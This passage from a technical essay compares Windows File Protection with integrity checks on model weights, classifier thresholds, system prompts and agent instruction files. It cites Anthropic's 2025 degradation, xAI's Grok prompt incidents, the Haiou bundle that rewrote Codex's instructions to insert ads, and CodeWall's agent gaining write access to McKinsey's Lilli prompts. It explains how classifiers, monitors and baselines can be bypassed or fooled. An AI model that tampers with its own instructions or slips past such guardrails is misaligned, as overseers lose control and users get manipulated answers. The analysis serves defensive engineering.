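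The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and once that happened their later messages tended to go there too.

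On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

At about the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each next word. The code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug, but Anthropic had removed it, believing the underlying problem was fixed.

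This account describes no change to the weights, so a signature check on them would presumably have passed throughout. A fuller manifest might not have helped much either. Anthropic had deployed the configuration and the new code itself, so an up-to-date baseline would have listed both as approved. The routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, which could have happened even if every server had the right files for its purpose.

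The compiler bug also complicates the first condition, because it shows that identical copies of a file can behave differently even when the file has one correct form. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. User reports prompted the investigation. Engineers had to find the fault by examining behaviour before they knew which changes to undo. Rolling back the faulty configuration and the new code then helped. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

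### Classifier thresholds and routing

Safety classifiers rely heavily on settings outside their files. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the system blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. The system would block a message that scores 0.7 if the threshold were 0.5, but let it through if the threshold were 0.9. The classifier's file and its hash are the same in both cases. If someone sets the threshold above the highest possible score, the classifier will never block anything, and its file will still pass verification.

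The message also has to reach the classifier. If a share *r* of harmful messages goes through the classifier, and the classifier blocks a share *d* of those, the system blocks *r* × *d* of all harmful messages. A classifier that catches 95% of what it sees gives 95% protection only when it sees everything. Suppose a routing error as large as the one in Anthropic's worst hour sent 16% of harmful messages to servers without a classifier. The system would then block 0.84 × 0.95 of them, or about 80%. (Anthropic's account concerns the quality of answers and does not mention classifiers.)

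A small mistake could let people use the model unscreened while every signed file remained intact. For example, an engineer might open a second route to the model for testing and forget to close it, leaving it available to anyone who found it.

The operator must also decide what happens when the classifier doesn't answer in time. If the rule is to let the message through, an overloaded classifier offers no protection. To show that a classifier ran on a particular message, the operator needs attestation (a signed statement of which software ran) or at least logs that are hard to alter.

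### A manifest for a small deployment

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on two of its own servers. It has downloaded a compressed model, trained an adapter on its past support conversations and added a safety classifier. An engineer gathers everything that can be stored as a file into one folder and signs a manifest for it. Someone then verifies the copy on the first server, and every hash matches.

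| Entry in the manifest | What the match establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | The weights, and the tokenizer inside the same file, are the ones the engineer approved | That they came from the original model by honest compression |
| Chat template | The approved template is on the disk | That the server uses it instead of the one built into the model file |
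| Adapter | The adapter is the approved one | That the server has loaded it, and no other |
| Sampling settings | The approved defaults are on the disk | That requests don't override them |
| System prompt | The approved text is on the disk | What else the server adds to the model's instructions |
| Classifier | Its weights are the approved ones | Its threshold, or whether any message reaches it |
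| Safety settings | The approved threshold and time-out rule are on the disk | That the running server uses those values |
| Routing rules | The approved rules are on the disk | That traffic follows them and has no other way to the model |
| Server program | The approved program is on the disk | That the compiler, drivers and hardware beneath it work correctly |

The coverage in the middle column is useful. If someone edits the threshold in the safety settings from 0.5 to 0.9, verification fails, and a restoring program could put 0.5 back. But if the same person sets the threshold with an option when starting the server, the file still contains 0.5 and every hash matches. Another gap is that nobody has verified the second server's copy. In every row, approval means only that the engineer signed the file, not that the file is safe.

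The company can design the system to narrow some of these gaps. It can write the server program to read its threshold only from the signed file and to refuse to start if anyone supplies another value. It can also put the start-up command in the manifest and block every network path to the model except the one through the classifier. These steps turn a setting that somebody could change on the spot into a file with one correct form, which a baseline needs.

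If the manifest includes safety settings, every adjustment to them needs a new signature. This was manageable for Windows system files, which changed only when Microsoft released an update. A company that adjusts its threshold every few days may find re-signing a nuisance and leave the safety settings out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes much the same habit among people who share models, who leave templates and configuration files unsigned because they treat them as freely editable.

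## Checking files at load time and checking what is running

The third condition is that the system detects changes before they do harm. A manifest records what the files should contain, but a checker still has to compare it with the right copy in time. Windows File Protection came fairly close to meeting this condition, because Windows notified it soon after any write to a protected folder. For a deployed model, a change can go undetected for weeks, because the model runs from a copy in memory rather than from its files.

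When a server starts, it copies the model's weights from disk into the memory of one or more accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. It then uses the copy in memory to answer requests. If someone later edits the file on disk, a file watcher can detect the edit and restore the file, even though the edit never reached the running model. But the watcher cannot detect a change to the copy in accelerator memory, because the file on disk stays correct.

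Restarting the server removes a change made to the weights in memory, because the server reloads them from the file. But the file passes its check at every start, so nobody learns that the model ran with the wrong weights between restarts.

### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks something and uses it later, assuming it hasn't changed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how the gap arises when a server loads a model. The server's general-purpose processor (CPU) hashes the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Someone with access to the accelerator's memory, or to the connection between the two chips, could alter the weights after the CPU has approved them. When checks are slow, operators are also tempted to reuse a saved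 result, which may be out of date.

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SILK* that weights that were correct at loading can change before a later read, because an accelerator moves them through memory repeatedly while it works. The server may check the weights once and then use them millions of times.

Such changes can happen without an attacker, because radiation, heat and electrical interference can all flip bits in memory. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have also shown that memory faults can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

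### How long a full check takes

The obvious remedy is to check the weights again while the model is running. To estimate the cost, assume a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. That is 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, and the checker has to read all of it:

- at 2 GB/s, hashing takes 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes;
- at 20 GB/s, it takes 50 seconds.

The slower speed is about right for a CPU. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. Some hash algorithms are much slower. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6 GB model took up to 26 seconds, or about 0.33 GB/s. At that speed, 1 TB would take 50 minutes.

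A model this size wouldn't fit on one accelerator anyway. NVIDIA's B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). If an operator spread the weights evenly over eight B200s, each would hold 125 GB. If the chips hashed their shares in parallel at 20 GB/s each, the check would take about 6 seconds.

If the checker runs every *T* seconds and the time each check takes is ignored, a change at a random moment stays undetected for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. Multiplying that time by the request rate gives the number of answers the altered model produces before detection. The table assumes one copy of the model answering 100 requests per second.

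| Interval between checks | Average time undetected | Answers affected on average | Answers affected at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| 500 seconds | 250 seconds | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 50 seconds | 25 seconds | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 300 | 600 |

In the last three rows, the checker runs continuously, so the checking time does matter. If the checker reports only at the end of each pass, it won't catch a change to a part it has already read until the end of the next pass. The average delay rises to *T* and the maximum to 2*T*. Comparing each block of weights as soon as the checker reads it reduces these to *T*/2 and *T*.

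An affected answer may be harmless. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) discusses an image classifier whose accuracy fell by less than 1% when 100 bits were flipped at random. Deliberate changes can do far more damage, and someone who can reverse a change before the next check can avoid detection. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that infrequent checks can still be enough against deliberate memory faults, because each fault takes a lot of time and effort to cause. That seems reasonable for faults, but the argument wouldn't apply to an intruder who can simply write to accelerator memory.

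### Hashing on the accelerator

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose moving the hashing to the accelerator. This checks the weights where they are in use, and accelerators can read their own memory much faster than a CPU can. They say hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on an accelerator. An example command in their paper repeats the check every 30 seconds.

Gan and Ghodsi measured the gain on an NVIDIA workstation GPU using five models, the largest of which was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. Their fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, a common hash algorithm for which many CPUs have special instructions. If the 26-second CPU time and the 269-fold gain belong to the same algorithm, hashing GPT2-XL took about a tenth of a second, a rate of nearly 90 GB/s. That would make 20 GB/s a cautious assumption,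 although GPT2-XL is far smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

The method uses a hash tree. The program divides the weights into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until only one hash remains. An accelerator can hash thousands of blocks at once, whereas the usual way of hashing a file goes through it in order. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, a 1 TB model would have about 122 million blocks and 27 levels of pairing above them.

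If an operator deliberately updates one block, the program recomputes only that block's hash and the 27 above it. To find an unexpected change, the checker still has to read every block, because the change could be in any of them, but the tree can then show where it is. Gan and Ghodsi's program can also record a separate hash for each layer of the model, so a restoring program could replace one layer instead of the whole model. Hashing by layer was usually the slowest of their three methods.

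Hashing a running model can also take a lot of memory. The experiments used PyTorch, a popular program library that scatters a model's layers around accelerator memory. Copying the layers into one continuous block before hashing them took another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL, as much as the model itself. Hashing them where they were took only 54 MB. The operator also needs a baseline that matches the weights in memory. Some server programs may rearrange or compress weights as they load them, so the result won't match a hash of the file. The operator would then have to record a second set of hashes from a copy known to be good.

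Neither proposal fully closes the gap on today's hardware. Gan and Ghodsi designed theirs to catch tampering before the weights reach accelerator memory. An operator could run the same hash again later, but each run would take some of the accelerator's time. Spoczynski and Melara want repeated checks, but they say hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification depend on a future Intel technology. Until that technology is available, an intruder who controls the accelerator's software might be able to make the checker report a match.

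### Checks inside the weights

A check every few seconds still lets the system give some answers from altered weights before the next check. Qi and colleagues designed a small guard circuit that checks each piece of the weights as the chip reads it. They assume that the chip is trustworthy and that everything outside it, including the memory, may not be.

The usual way to do this is to store a short tag, computed with a secret key, beside each piece of data. But the chip must then fetch the tags as well as the weights, which takes time. SILK hides most of the checking information in the weights themselves. It divides 4-bit weights into units of 512 and uses the lowest bit of each weight, which affects its value least. The secret key determines 36 sums over these bits, each of which must be odd or even as specified. Many combinations of bits satisfy all 36, so the compression program can look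 for one that does little damage and then adjust later weights to compensate.

Putting the checks in fixed positions raised the perplexity of TinyLlama, a small model, by 29.5%, while SILK raised it by 0.07%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. SILK's average increase stayed below 0.4% for every 4-bit model in the main tests.

There is a circularity to get round, because storing a check in the weights changes the data that the check is supposed to cover. SILK leaves a unit's lowest bits out of its own check and includes them in the next unit's calculation. The guard then releases data in stages:

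1. A unit that passes its own check waits in a buffer.
2. In the fastest setting, the chip may compute with it once the next unit has passed too.
3. Results leave the chip only after the guard has verified a longer tag covering 32 units.

If a check fails, the guard discards the results, and after 64 failures it locks the key. According to Qi and colleagues' analysis, an attacker has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of getting altered weights into a computation before the key is locked. Reading all the weights of a small Qwen model took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with a conventional design using separate tags. These figures come from simulated hardware, and nobody can add the guard to an accelerator already in a data centre.

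SILK detects changes but doesn't repair them, so the operator would still need a good copy of the weights. It also complicates the first condition, because the hidden checks depend on a device's key. Two devices with different keys would hold slightly different weights, and each version would need its own entry in a manifest.

### Repairing weights in memory

Error-correcting memory already repairs some faults automatically. It stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, and the hardware uses them to find a wrong bit and flip it back. Windows File Protection did something very similar, but it needed a complete spare copy. The usual kind of error-correcting memory corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite a field study of server memory in which a substantial share of faults were beyond this kind's ability to handle. Li and colleagues add that error-correcting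 memory protects against random errors but not deliberate ones.

Their own scheme, RADAR, dates from 2021 and protects image classifiers. It sorts the weights into groups and computes a two-bit checksum for each group, using a secret key. The correct checksums stay in secure memory on the chip, where they take up only 5.6 KB for a classifier called ResNet-18. As the chip fetches the weights, it recomputes the checksums, and if one doesn't match, it sets every weight in that group to zero.

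Zero is a reasonable guess for a corrupted weight's original value because most weights are small, and the worst damage came from faults that turned a small weight into a large one. Ten deliberately chosen bit changes cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. RADAR restored accuracy to 66% with groups of 128 weights and to 61% with groups of 512, while adding less than 1% to the running time.

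RADAR therefore restored most of the accuracy but not the original weights. The repaired model would still fail a hash check because it would differ from the approved model. This may be an acceptable stopgap for an image classifier, but a language model could regain its average accuracy without regaining a particular behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

LM-Fix, the scheme by Tahmasivand and colleagues, restores the original values. After each answer, and before the user receives it, LM-Fix runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the resulting internal numbers with a stored reference. A mismatch means something has changed. With a test input of 200 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), it detected 91% to 99.8% of single-bit changes across ten model configurations and increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. The changes it missed were mostly in the least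 significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

To repair the damage, the program first clears the system cache, in case the fault is there. If that doesn't help, it finds the faulty layer and narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. The program has stored the correct outputs of each layer for known inputs, so it can treat the damaged weights as unknowns and solve for them. It uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding errors and restore every bit exactly. The method can recover up to 50 weights per layer and needs extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's. It was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. The server then answers the user's prompt again with the repaired weights. If the faults keep coming back, the program alerts an administrator.

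All this assumes that the stored reference is correct and that the same test always gives exactly the same numbers. The numbers can vary because busy servers process many requests together, and the grouping can affect how the arithmetic rounds. An operator would probably have to run the test under fixed conditions to avoid false alarms.

*SANAI* (2026) spreads error-correcting bits through the weights themselves, so it needs no extra memory, and uses a secret key to protect against faults deliberately aimed at the correction scheme. Accuracy stayed close to normal at bit-error rates of up to 12%.

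### Other data the model relies on

Accelerator memory also holds data other than the weights that affects a model's answers. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, a server can process that text once and keep the intermediate results in a KV cache. An error in a stored block then affects every request that reuses it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block when the server finishes computing it and checking the hash at every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the server discards the block and computes it again from the weights. This form of restoration doesn't need a spare copy, but the new block is correct only if the weights and the prompt are still correct.

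*Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) applies recomputation to document search. Some AI systems look up documents before answering and search by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A publisher can sign a package of texts and embeddings, but the signature doesn't show that the embeddings match the texts. In the paper's test, a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, recomputed the embeddings on an add-on accelerator. Checking eight embeddings per second slowed the language model on the same machine by 1.3%, compared with 23% to 31% when the CPU did the work.

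The accelerator produced identical results in repeated runs, so the device could compare the embeddings bit for bit. The researchers tested only one chip, and a second chip of the same type might give different results. They also considered accepting near matches, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences that occur without tampering would have let an attacker who controlled the embeddings displace the right document for nearly every query. In one test, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem with compressed weights.

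### What attestation establishes

All of these checks are for the operator's own use. A customer or remote auditor also has to trust the operator's report of the results. Attestation replaces some of that trust with a statement signed by the hardware. It normally comes with confidential computing, a set of processor features that isolate a program even from the machine's administrator.

The process starts before the operating system does. According to *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, a secure processor inside the CPU hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the programs that run on top. The accelerator produces a report of its own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains how a verifier handles that report:

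1. It reads which driver and firmware versions the accelerator has.
2. It fetches NVIDIA's signed lists of the correct hashes for those versions and checks the signatures.
3. It compares the hashes in the report, which has room for 64, with the permitted values.
4. If any of them differs, it concludes that the accelerator is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA's lists do the same job as the Windows catalogues, with a hardware manufacturer in Microsoft's place. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for AI systems that help to assess grant applications, notes that the reliability of the evidence depends on the hardware, the vendor's own attestation service and how up to date the verifier's reference list is.

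Slowdown is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. With a good configuration, the protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. With standard software, it reduced throughput by 30% to 40%, mostly because of settings that an operator can change. They measured speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

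A valid accelerator report shows that the chip is genuine and has the expected firmware and configuration, but it doesn't identify the model. To cover the weights, the operator has to include them in what the hardware measures at launch, or have a measured program hash them and refuse to load weights whose hash doesn't match. Even then, the measurement describes the system only at launch, so the gap between check and use remains, although the isolation should make the running system harder to change.

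How much harder remains uncertain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that NVIDIA's system encrypted most commands and data but left some coordination signals exposed, which might let a hostile host interfere with the order in which commands run. Sources also disagree about accelerator memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that NVIDIA's H100 leaves its memory unprotected and that the next generation adds encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations control access to the memory but store the weights in it unencrypted. If *CloakLM* is right, the hardware should keep other programs out of the memory, but access control alone can't correct errors caused by a failing memory cell.

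### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also help check whether a message went through the safety classifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for developers who want to show that their AI agent uses a particular guardrail, meaning a classifier or other check on what the agent does. The developer places the private agent inside a public program that contains the guardrail's code and settings, and everything entering or leaving the agent passes through this program. The hardware hashes the program when it loads and, for each response, signs a statement containing that hash and a second hash, of the user's message and the response.

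The user can check the statement without contacting the developer or seeing the agent's system prompt. In tests, verification failed every time the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the statement or the response. Producing a statement took about 98 milliseconds, and running the agent and guardrail in the protected environment increased response times by 34% on average. The server cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one.

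This provides protection that a signed classifier file does not. If the guardrail's threshold is among its measured settings, nobody can change the threshold without changing the hash. Each statement also applies to one particular response. But the agent is not measured, so a flaw in the surrounding program might let the agent bypass the guardrail.

The experiment also did not measure the classifier's weights. The guardrail sent messages to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, through an outside company's service. The statement therefore showed that the program had requested a verdict from that service, but not which weights had produced the verdict. Running the classifier inside the protected environment could fix this, but would require a larger machine.

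Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. Even without dishonesty, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so the other 46% could have passed with a valid attestation.

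## System prompts and agent instruction files

Written instructions are tiny compared with a model's weights. A long system prompt might be 10 KB, which a CPU could hash in about five microseconds. A server could therefore check its prompt before every request, leaving almost no time for an unapproved change to do harm. Like comdlg32.dll and the other system files that Windows File Protection guarded, a prompt also has an exact approved version, which should change only when somebody responsible decides to change it.

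AI agents take similar instructions from ordinary text files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps them in a folder called the workspace. SOUL.md describes the agent's character, and AGENTS.md contains its working instructions. Other files hold facts about the user, notes about tools, recurring tasks and the agent's memories. The agent reads the files again in later sessions, so an edit can affect its behaviour long afterwards.

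### A restoring tool for OpenClaw

The security company Prompt Security publishes soul-guardian, an open-source tool that checks these files and puts some of them back. Of the AI tools described so far, it is the closest to Windows File Protection. ClawHub's *soul-guardian* page, in a registry of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, shows about 3,000 downloads. The tool works as follows:

1. The user runs a command that copies the protected files as they are and records a SHA-256 hash of each. These copies become the baseline.
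2. The tool hashes the files again later and compares the results. The agent can run this check as one of its recurring tasks, or the operating system can schedule it. The tool can also run continuously and check every 30 seconds, for example.
3. If a file has changed, the tool saves the difference between the two versions, so that the user can read which lines are new and which have gone.
4. If the file is SOUL.md or AGENTS.md, the tool restores the approved copy and alerts the user. For five other files, including MEMORY.md, it only sends an alert. It ignores the notes in the agent's memory folder.
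5. It records the event in a log.
6. If the user wanted the change, a second command approves the new version, which then becomes the baseline.

The log is hash-chained, meaning each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a command that verifies the log will detect the mismatch. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so the chain is more useful if a copy of the latest hash is kept somewhere else.

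The tool restores a file by replacing it in one step, so the agent can't read a half-written version. It rejects symbolic links (entries that point to a file elsewhere) because they could lead it to overwrite the wrong file.

| | Windows File Protection | soul-guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Files it restores | About 2,700 system files | Two instruction files by default |
| How it recognises the right version | A hash in a catalogue that Microsoft signed | A hash of the copy that somebody approved with a command |
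| When it checks | Soon after a write | At set intervals |
| Where the good copy comes from | The cache, the network or the CD | A saved copy in the tool's own folder |
| What the user learns | Often nothing, apart from a log entry | An alert, with the difference saved |
| How intended changes get through | Updates that Microsoft signed | The approval command |

The second row matters most. Microsoft signed its catalogues with a key that was never on the user's computer, so a program running there could not produce a valid new catalogue. But anyone who can run soul-guardian's approval command can change its baseline. The command has a field for the approver's name, but whoever runs the command fills it in. An agent with permission to run commands could presumably run this one too.

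Tessl's *soul-guardian* page, which covers a later version, includes an instruction to check the publisher's signature on the release before installing it. That signature lets users verify that the tool came from Prompt Security, but it doesn't cover the files the tool checks, which only the user approves, by running a command. No publisher could sign all of these files in advance, because users write their own versions of SOUL.md. A user could sign each baseline with a key kept on another device, but would then need that device for every edit.

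Prompt Security says the tool can't prove who made a change, doesn't replace backups, and can't protect the files if an attacker controls both the workspace and the state directory, which holds the approved copies. According to the security review on ClawHub, the state directory is inside the workspace by default, so an intruder who can write to the whole workspace controls both. Prompt Security recommends moving the state directory elsewhere.

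The recommended schedule has a similar problem. The user adds the check to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent's list of recurring tasks, so the check depends on one of the files it is supposed to monitor. Scheduling the check through the operating system avoids this.

The ClawHub review also warns users to inspect the baseline before they turn on automatic restoration, because the tool will restore any malicious instructions in the approved copy. ClawHub's 1 May audit of *soul-guardian* (2026) adds that users who edit a file on purpose but forget to approve the edit will lose it at the next check.

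### An add-on that edited an agent's instructions

At least one software bundle has already altered an agent's instruction file, much as installers once overwrote Windows system files. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle that the security company Check Point examined. Its stated purpose was to remove restrictions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also edited the instructions that Codex reads in every session, so that an ordinary greeting could produce an advertisement for another company's AI service. Check Point found no sign that the service was malicious or that the bundle stole anything, but the same kind of edit could bias an agent's technical advice, which a user would be much less likely to notice than an advertisement.

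A tool like soul-guardian would have caught this edit if the user had approved a baseline before installing the bundle. But the user installed the bundle on purpose and presumably wanted some of its changes, and restoring the whole file removes those too. The user may then approve the changed file to get them back, which also brings back the advertisement. The saved difference is more useful here than the restored file, provided the user reads it.

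### Grok in February and May 2025

Whether a baseline helps a company depends on how an unwanted change reaches the instructions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has explained three episodes in 2025 in which the instructions for its chatbot Grok changed in ways it said it had not intended, each by a different route.

In February, about a week after the release of Grok 3, users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it. xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that "the system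 is working as it should".

A signed baseline would probably have made no difference, because the change seems to have gone through xAI's normal release process, which would have signed the new prompt. Automatic restoration would then have protected the bad line. A reviewer who had to read and approve the exact wording would have had a better chance of catching the change, although xAI's reviewers missed it. Outsiders caught it because Grok would print its instructions when a user asked.

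Removing the line did not fully restore the old behaviour either. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer afterwards, and that in April tests it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. If so, a perfect baseline for the prompt would have covered only part of what determined Grok's answers.

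At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including, according to The Decoder, one about a picture of a dog. xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the previous prompt. It said its review process had been "circumvented", but did not explain how or name the person responsible.

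xAI promised to do the following:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Signed restoration suits this episode best of the three. xAI had a review process, but apparently nothing on the live system checked that a prompt had been through it. If the last reviewer signed the approved text and the server checked that signature before using any prompt, an edit that skipped review would have no valid signature, and the server could immediately restore the last signed version. The same check would make review mandatory. This still depends on dividing powers among staff, as described earlier.

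### The July 2025 update

In early July, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, this time officially. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users complained its answers had shifted to the right. Checking the prompt against a signed baseline would not have flagged this change, because xAI had approved the new wording.

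A far worse incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that the X bot depended on. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that the company no longer used. Grok posted antisemitic material and, according to the headline of NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), took a Nazi-themed name. The update was live for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI paused the bot's replies on the evening of 8 July, and later removed the old code and reorganised the system.

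According to KEYT, the instructions xAI blamed included one for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for that text in the history of xAI's published prompts and found it had never been there. xAI was updating the public copies by hand, and he urged the company to publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

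SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page describes the public files as templates, which are texts with slots that a program fills in when it builds the finished prompt. If a slot holds today's date, the hash of the finished prompt changes at midnight, even though the template's hash stays the same. So an operator can sign the template in advance but not the finished prompt that the model reads.

If, as xAI's account suggests, the old instructions behind the July fault came in through the surrounding code, a signature on the template would have missed the fault and restoring the prompt file would not have fixed it. A check against a manifest that also covered the code would probably have passed too, as with Anthropic's faulty updates.

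A check on the finished prompt could have caught the old instructions that appeared with the code update. Just before the model reads the prompt, a checker would compare it with the signed template and allow differences only in the slots, each of which would have a rule for what it may contain. The date slot would accept only a date. An extra paragraph about political correctness would match neither the template nor a slot, and the server could refuse to use the prompt. If reviewers had seen the finished prompts from before and after the update side by side, the old instructions should have stood out. Reviewing the finished text would have mattered more than restoration because it could have stopped the update before anybody used it.

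### What xAI has done since

xAI changed the prompt again within days. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports an edit, covered on 15 July, that responded to complaints about Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before it answered. Three publicly reported changes in about two weeks give some idea of how often a live prompt can need a new signature.

The company has largely kept its promise to publish. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, including those for the X bot. Of the eight companies the institute examined, only xAI and Anthropic published prompts for their main models. Anthropic's prompts covered its website and apps but not its developer API, and an earlier version left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Publication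 lets outsiders find a bad line, as they did in February, but only if the published text is the text in use. Readers can't check that unless the operator also supplies something like the attestation described earlier.

Outsiders have little evidence about the other two promises. In the July 2026 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine companies, with an F overall, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Those grades cover far more than prompts, so they don't show whether an employee could still edit one without review. Grok has continued to give bad answers. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records an urgent investigation in March 2026 into hateful posts that Grok had written at users' request. The entry gives no sign that the prompt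 had been changed, and a model can write such posts with its approved instructions in place.

### Writable prompts at McKinsey

An outsider could also reach the prompts directly. Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search company research and analyse documents. At the end of February 2026, an AI agent built by the security firm CodeWall got into Lilli's database within two hours. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the database, which held Lilli's system prompts.

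CodeWall counts 95 configurations across 12 model types, including model settings as well as prompts. Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, described them to The Stack as 95 writable system prompts and argued that an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli answered every employee. CodeWall does not claim that it or anyone else rewrote a prompt.

CodeWall told McKinsey about the vulnerability on 1 March and, according to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the openings the next day. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability on 11 March and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, which an outside forensics firm supported, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. McKinsey did not mention the prompts in its statement.

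CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so the details call for some caution. BeyondMachines reports that independent analysts noticed a lack of screenshots or other proof, so some of the larger figures may count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claim of write access to CodeWall's own report. However, CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the blog post before it was published, which makes a serious error about the prompts less likely.

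None of Lilli's prompts had been altered, so a baseline would have had nothing to detect. If an attacker had changed one, a tool that monitors files, such as soul-guardian, would have missed it because the prompts were stored in a database. Signatures can protect database records just as well as files. McKinsey could sign each approved prompt and have Lilli check the signature whenever it loads one. Hashing 95 prompts of 10 KB each would take about half a millisecond.

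This would work only if the signing key and the spare copies were kept outside the database, because an attacker who can rewrite a prompt can also rewrite an unsigned hash stored beside it. Each signature would have to cover the prompt's name and purpose as well as its text. Otherwise an attacker could replace a strict assistant's prompt with a validly signed one from a more permissive assistant, and every signature would still pass.

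With those precautions, restoration would have protected the prompts much better than mandatory review, since an intruder who writes directly to the database bypasses review. But it would not have protected the 46.5 million chat messages that CodeWall says were exposed, so closing the way in was more urgent.

### Files that are meant to change

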